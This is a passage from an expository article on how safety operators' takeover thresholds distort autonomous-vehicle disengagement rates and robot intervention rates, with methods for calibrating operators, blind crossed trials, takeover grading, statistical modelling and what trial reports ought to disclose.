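Even a consistent trend describes only supervised operation. Cruise's figure rose from about 30,000 to 40,000 miles per disengagement in 2021, and Templeton judged several companies ready to deploy. In 2023, Cruise's driverless cars blocked emergency responders, and one dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. Cruise then lost its driverless permit, according to the California State Assembly.

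Before comparing two published rates, a reader should check that these things match:

- What the company counts. Templeton's guess is that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement are trying to report only genuine safety cases, and that those below may be counting more.
- Who starts the takeovers, and whether the count includes ones that company policy requires.
- The unit and the miles. Both rates should use miles or both should use hours, and neither should include driving without an operator.
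- The roads, speeds, weather and time of day.
- The operators' instructions, training, shift lengths and experience with the current software.

Both rates must also be based on enough takeovers. If the two sites logged equal miles and the takeovers are independent, about 50 at one site and 25 at the other are enough to detect a twofold difference reliably.

Waymo's and Cruise's 2018 figures have enough events to compare, but the public reports don't establish that the two companies match on any item on the list. Cruise in particular liked to stress how complex its roads were, according to 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*. When the counting rules match but the operators' instructions are unknown, a gap smaller than about tenfold is best treated as inconclusive, because a one-standard-deviation difference in threshold produced gaps of two to ten times in the earlier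 examples.

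## Measuring operators' thresholds and adjusting the rates

The team that runs a trial can adjust for operators' thresholds much better than an outsider with only published rates, because it can measure how readily each operator takes over and choose who supervises which vehicle. The six steps below are in the order a team would carry them out. A team that can do only one of them should have the same operators supervise every system it compares.

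### Write the takeover criterion

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a run that three of them watched. The robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two considered the run a failure and the third a success. They recommend writing detailed criteria before a trial and having someone other than the writer apply them, because that person will notice the gaps.

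A rule to take over if the car is less than 2.5 seconds from contact and hasn't begun to brake would be more usable than "take over when necessary for safety". For the car behind the cyclist, 2.5 seconds is a gap of 20 metres. A reaction time of 0.87 seconds uses up 7 metres and firm braking another 5.3, which leaves almost 8 to spare.

Operators need practice to judge 2.5 seconds by eye, so the rule should come with example clips showing when to take over behind a cyclist, at a junction and near a pedestrian. It should also include examples of odd behaviour that operators should let pass. Traffic violations and uncomfortable driving need their own rules. For a robot arm, the criterion should include a time limit, such as 20 seconds without getting closer to the object. Otherwise each operator has to decide how slow is too slow, as the *Q-OIL* participants did.

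On a public road, the criterion can only set the latest moment for a takeover. Operators must remain free to act earlier, and the team can mark those takeovers as precautionary in the log. Writing the rule and choosing examples probably takes a few days. The bigger drawback is that the team can't change the rule until the comparison is over.

### Show every operator the same clips

A set of calibration clips shows how operators differ before test driving begins. Each operator watches the same recorded events and presses a button when they would take over. Recordings of runs in which nobody intervened, like operator C's, are best because viewers can stop them at any point, as in the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues. A recording that contains a takeover has to end before the driver acts, so it can't show how much longer a more tolerant viewer would have waited.

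Teams without enough recordings of their own could use the clips that Wang and Zhou collected, which are each 20 seconds long with the logged switch to manual driving in the middle. They would need to vary the lengths so that viewers don't learn to expect something after ten seconds. Ending the clips at the logged switch would also be too late, because in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the assistance switched off. For the same reason, a trial should time takeovers from the operator's first input.

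The choice of clips can shift the threshold. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), researchers first showed people ten videos in which the car either handled everything safely, which was meant to create too much trust, or failed, which was meant to create too little. They then paused each of 20 test videos before the car's decision and asked whether the viewer wanted to take over. A calibration set should therefore have the same mix of harmless and dangerous clips for everyone, in a random order, and should not reveal how each event ended.

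Suppose two operators watch 100 clips. Both act in 30 and neither acts in 50, so they agree on 80. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two acted independently. If the first operator acts alone in 18 clips and the second alone in 2, $p_e$ is 0.51 and kappa is 0.59. If each acts alone in 10 clips, kappa is almost the same, at 0.58. But in the first case the disagreement runs nearly all one way, so the first operator probably has a lower threshold ($z = 16/\sqrt{20} \approx 3.6$ on the test used earlier for counts). In the second case the two operators are equally ready to act but disagree about which events are dangerous. A report should therefore give the direction of the disagreements as well as kappa.

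For events in which most people act, the team can also calculate how many seconds before or after the group's median each operator pressed the button. The team can detect drift in thresholds by repeating the exercise every few months with a matched set of new clips. If a fleet's operators act in 40% of clips in January and 30% in June, their threshold has probably risen, regardless of any software changes. Sixty clips of 20 seconds take 20 minutes to watch, so this is the quickest measurement, but it is also the least realistic, because a person at a desk has no vehicle to control and can't get hurt.

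### Seed faults on a closed track

A seeded fault is a failure or hazard that testers introduce to see whether and when the operator reacts. *Apparatus and Method for Safety Driver Training*, a patent application, describes software that injects chosen faults into an automated vehicle and measures the driver's reaction time. The refresher courses that AVSC recommends already include fault drills, so a company could take its measurements during those drills instead of paying for separate sessions.

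Gradual faults are well suited to measuring an operator's takeover threshold. For example, a car can approach a soft target repeatedly, with testers disabling its brakes on some runs and letting it brake late but safely on others. Sudden, unmistakable faults, such as a jerk of the steering wheel, are better for measuring reaction time because the operator does not have to decide whether to intervene. Testers know exactly when each fault began, whereas reviewers of road footage have to guess.

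The team can then calculate each operator's threshold and sensitivity from the hit and false-alarm rates, using the formulas from the worked example. Suppose an operator takes over in 17 of 20 runs with a fault and 6 of 40 harmless runs. The false-alarm rate of 15% gives a threshold of 1.04, and combining it with the hit rate of 85% gives a sensitivity of 2.07. The team can also average the clearance at which each operator acted, as McPherson and colleagues did with simulated robots.

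One session gives only a rough estimate of an operator's threshold. Six false alarms in 40 runs are compatible with a threshold anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.47. In the 10,000-mile example, an operator at the lower end of that range would take over almost four times as often as one at the upper end. A single session can therefore identify an extreme operator but can't rank a whole team. Pooling several sessions makes the results more useful.

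People respond more readily when hazards are common, so the share of runs with faults also affects the results. If only 4% of runs have faults, presenting 20 faults takes 500 runs, or nearly 17 hours per operator at two minutes per run. Most teams will accept a higher share and use the results to compare operators with each other, not to estimate their thresholds on the road.

Simulators are cheaper, and AVSC accepts them for training in dangerous scenarios. But the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It also cites reports from four manufacturers whose drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A car moving at 13 metres per second travels about 30 metres in the time between those two averages, so a standard reaction time from the literature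 is a poor substitute for measuring a trial's own operators.

### Give every operator every system

In a crossed design, the same operators supervise every system in the comparison. Robot laboratories already do something similar when they score success. In *RoboArena* (2025), a central server assigns each evaluator two robot policies (the programs that choose a robot's movements). The evaluator runs both from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which policies they are.

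The order of testing can also distort comparisons between policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed in all eight runs from the same starting positions. If the team had tested a new policy after the move and compared it with the old results, they would have blamed the new policy for the drop in success. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), researchers ran every policy in a random order from one starting position before moving to the next, which spreads changes in lighting, wear and operator attention over all the policies.

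Hiding a policy's name helps less if its label stays the same, because an operator soon learns that "policy 2" drops things. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) used anonymous labels and rotated the order in each of 28 matched blocks, with 420 trials total. *Mulligan* (2026) went further by reshuffling the labels for every starting position.

Testers can also influence results when they set up a trial. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes experienced testers who, after seeing earlier runs, changed where they placed objects in ways that looked random but improved later results. Whoever sets up a robot trial should therefore place objects according to a fixed plan or a reference photograph.

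For cars, each operator should drive each version on each route, in both morning and afternoon shifts and in random order. Someone other than the operator should load the software. A bad drive may make operators warier on the next one, so it helps to exclude the first few miles after each switch, or at least to have each version come first equally often.

Hiding the version from operators can conflict with the daily briefings on software updates in AVSC's guidance, which SAE International's *J3018* (2020) incorporates. A workable compromise is to brief operators on the limitations of both versions without revealing which one is in the car. This may make them more cautious than either version requires, but they would be equally cautious with both. If one version has a dangerous fault that needs special attention, operators have to know when they are driving it, and the report should state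 that the comparison wasn't blind.

Operators may recognise a version by how it drives, so at the end of each shift the team can ask them to guess which version they supervised. In 100 shifts with two versions, about 50 guesses should be right by chance, and 65 would show that the blinding had failed.

The main practical difficulties are training everyone on both versions, switching software between shifts and keeping the old version roadworthy. Comparing two companies this way would be harder, because each would have to let the other's operators or a neutral group into its cars.

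### Grade takeovers without knowing the version

Reviewers should grade each takeover from video with the version, date and operator's name removed. Two grades are useful, one for whether the takeover was reasonable given what the operator could see and one for whether it was needed. Operator B's takeover behind the cyclist was reasonable but unneeded. Reviewers should give the first grade before they learn what the car would have done, or hindsight will influence it.

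Video and measurements do not always show why an operator took over. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterScenes*, collected 1,190 traffic encounters in Shanghai with a production car in assisted mode. A takeover occurred in 5.9% of them. The median minimum time to collision was 0.97 seconds in encounters with a takeover and 2.99 seconds in the others. But in one takeover the car still had plenty of room, and the researchers learned only from an interview that the driver had anticipated how the situation would develop. Operators should therefore record their reasons soon after each drive, and reviewers should see these notes with anything that reveals the software version removed.

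Simulation helps with the second grade. In the method that Schwall and colleagues describe, Waymo takes the software that was running on the drive, gives it the car's position, motion and sensor data from before the takeover, and simulates what the car would have done next. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user's recorded position, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movement with a model of human reactions. In their example, a car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps the original speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If the simulation replayed that driver's recorded movement while the simulated car slowed, it could show a rear-end collision that probably wouldn't have happened.

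Waymo's published results use a single reaction for each situation, although people's reactions vary. Reviewers could run the simulation with both quick and slow reactions, and mark the takeover as uncertain if only the slow reaction leads to contact. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive".

Reviewers must also check encounters in which nobody took over to find missed takeovers. Adding one such encounter for every takeover doubles the work. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every clip, 300 takeovers and 300 other encounters take 200 hours in total. Simulation takes even more work, since it requires complete sensor recordings and a working copy of each software version.

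### Fit the model

The last step separates the systems from the operators. Let $K_{ijr}$ be the number of takeovers when operator $j$ supervises system $i$ for $m_{ijr}$ miles on route $r$. Then

$$K_{ijr} \sim \text{Poisson}\!\left(m_{ijr}\,e^{\alpha_i + u_j + \rho_r}\right), \qquad u_j \sim N(0, s^2).$$

The terms $\alpha_i$, $\rho_r$ and $u_j$ represent the system, the route and the operator, and $s$ measures how much operators differ. A Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, but real takeovers often cluster, so the model also needs an extra term for each shift. Without it, the results will look too certain.

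Suppose $s$ is 0.8, an invented but plausible value. An operator one standard deviation above the average then takes over $e^{1.6}$, or about five, times as often as one a standard deviation below it. In the 10,000-mile example, the takeover rates of operators with thresholds of 1.04 and 1.96 would differ by the same factor.

If each system has its own $n$ operators, chance differences between the two groups can push the ratio of the rates up or down. In 95% of trials, the distortion will stay within a factor of

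$$\exp\!\left(1.96\,s\sqrt{2/n}\right)$$

in either direction. With four operators per system, the factor is 3.0. Two identical cars could easily appear to differ threefold, and driving more miles won't help, because it only measures the same eight people more precisely. With forty operators per system, the factor is 1.4.

Calibration results can reduce the distortion when a crossed design is impossible. If operators' clip or track scores explain half of the variation between them, adding the scores to the model lowers the unexplained $s$ from 0.8 to 0.57, and the factor for four operators falls from 3.0 to 2.2. Estimating how strongly the scores predict takeovers requires road data from more than a handful of operators.

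A crossed design works better because $u_j$ appears in both of an operator's counts and cancels in their ratio. In this invented trial, four operators each drive 5,000 miles with each version:

| Operator | Takeovers, old version | Takeovers, new version | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80 | 58 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 44 | 33 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 24 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 1.3 |
| All | 164 | 120 | 1.4 |

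The operators' takeover rates differ fivefold, but all four take over less often with the new version. The 95% range for the ratio between versions is about 1.1 to 1.7. If operators 1 and 2 had driven only the old version and operators 3 and 4 only the new one, the old version would have averaged 81 miles per takeover and the new one 345. With the groups swapped, the averages would have been 250 and 110, and the new version would have looked less than half as good as the old one.

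For an average operator, the team could report 147 miles per takeover with the old version and 200 with the new one. It should add that, with the old version, about two thirds of operators would fall between roughly 73 and 295 miles per takeover. That range is uncertain because the spread among operators, $s$, is estimated at 0.7 from only four people, and their data are compatible with a true $s$ from about 0.4 to 2.6.

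### When the operator's effect doesn't cancel

Operators' thresholds cancel out only if each operator treats both systems alike. Suppose instead that operators react differently to each system, and that these individual reactions have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale as $s$. In a crossed design, they can then distort the comparison by a factor of up to 1.5 with four operators, or 1.3 with eight. Adding operators reduces this kind of variation, but it doesn't help if nearly everyone trusts the new version more, because the whole group then shifts in the same direction.

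Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a model that shows how such differences arise. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and less likely if the jar is plastic. The person has to decide before seeing what the robot does. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\!\left(Q(s_t,a_h) - \bar{Q}(s_t) - c\right),$$

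where $Q(s_t,a_h)$ is the value of the action the human would take in state $s_t$, $\bar{Q}(s_t)$ is the value the human expects from the robot's own action, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. The full model averages over the actions that the human might choose.

The difference between the two values is the expected harm of not acting. With a harm of 2 and an effort of 1, the chance of stepping in is 84%. A plastic jar reduces the harm to 1 and the chance to 50%. The chance also falls to 50%, with no change in the actual danger, if the person has come to expect better behaviour from the robot or if a clumsier control raises the effort to 2.

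The same operator can treat two systems differently because one has a bad reputation or a stiffer override pedal. Hiding the version from the operator reduces the effect of reputation, and using identical controls removes the difference in effort. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted $c$ to keep interventions below 30%, so they could set the rate without changing the robot.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the model on ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants weren't told how often to intervene, and they intervened at a rate of around 30% to 40%. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model doesn't account for how people wait to see whether a robot recovers, and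 that it assumes people know fairly accurately what the robot will do.

### Are rankings safe if the rates aren't?

A developer might reply that operators distort the absolute rates but not the order, so the best system will still come first. *Q-OIL* offers an indirect test. Its researchers built three simulated supervisors and compared them with real interventions that they hadn't used to build them:

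| Simulated supervisor | Share of its interventions that matched a human one | Share of human interventions it caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps in at random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Steps in when the robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Steps in when recent progress stalls | 18% | 61% |

The progress-based supervisor did best, although more than four fifths of its interventions came at moments when the human hadn't intervened. The researchers then used each supervisor to train robots with six learning algorithms, and ranked the algorithms by the robots' final success rates. Four people had also supervised the same six algorithms. The ranking under the progress-based supervisor matched the human one exactly, but the other two supervisors produced different orders. The HIL algorithm did better with random interventions and worse with the supervisor that reacted to poor actions,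 while HG-DAgger did better with the latter.

So the rankings held when the supervisor roughly imitated human timing, but not with every supervisor. The evidence is limited, with only four people and six algorithms. The robots also learned from the interventions, so the supervisors affected how good the robots became as well as how they scored, whereas a test car's software usually doesn't change during a trial. *Q-OIL* also didn't rank anything by intervention rate.

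For intervention rates, simple arithmetic shows that an order can reverse. Suppose a jerky car has 990 harmless but alarming encounters and 10 dangerous ones in 10,000 miles, as in the original example. A smoother car has only 300 harmless ones but 30 dangers. The same operators supervise both:

| Car | Miles per takeover, threshold 1.5 | Miles per takeover, threshold 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jerky, 10 dangers | 134 | 897 |
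| Smooth, 30 dangers | 221 | 593 |

Cautious operators would rank the smooth car as safer, although it is three times as dangerous, while tolerant operators would rank the cars correctly. Blind grading prevents this error, because at the threshold of 1.5, reviewers would find about 8 needed takeovers in the jerky car and 25 in the smooth one. A crossed design doesn't prevent it, because the operators apply the same threshold to both cars.

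Rankings are reliable when one system has fewer encounters of both kinds. A team can partly check this by comparing the results from its most cautious and most tolerant operators. If both sets of results favour the same system, as those of all four operators did in the crossed trial, the ranking is more credible. If they disagree, the team should report the disagreement instead of averaging the results.

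### What the tests can't settle

Operators who know they are being measured will probably watch more closely and follow the written criterion more strictly, so the team can compare their track results with ordinary drives. If an operator typically brakes 3 seconds from contact on the track but 1.8 seconds in similar situations on the road, the road figure is the better guide to that person's intervention rate.

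Seeded faults may also differ from real ones. Testers can only stage failures they have thought of and can make safe, such as disabled brakes in front of a soft target. A real failure might be a slight misjudgement of where a pedestrian is heading, which is much harder to notice. Operators also know that a foam car can't hurt anyone. If the track results don't predict which operators take over most often on the road, the team shouldn't use them to adjust its rates.

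No company can responsibly ask operators on a public road to wait longer just to see what happens. The model therefore can't recover the outcomes of encounters that a cautious operator ended early, and simulation and track tests provide only some of this missing information. Estimates for a car with no operator, or for a threshold far above any that the operators used, are guesses.

### What to disclose

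Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that robotics papers often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. A report with an intervention rate should include at least:

- the written takeover criterion, with its examples and the date of every change;
- what counts as a takeover, and how many the company excluded and why;
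- takeovers and miles for each operator (under a code), system and route, with the share of time under human control for robots;
- the number of operators, their training and experience, and their shift and break lengths;
- who supervised which system, how the team assigned them, and whether they knew or guessed the version;
- the results of calibration clips and seeded faults, including misses, false alarms and reaction times;
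- how many takeovers reviewers graded as needed, how often the reviewers agreed, and what the simulation assumed about other road users;
- near misses in which nobody took over;
- the estimated ratio between systems with its uncertainty, and the spread between operators, $s$.

Companies may object that some of this is commercially sensitive or could identify employees, and identification is a real risk in a team of four. But publishing the number of operators, the assignment method and $s$ reveals little about any individual, and lets readers calculate how much differences between operators could have distorted the comparison.
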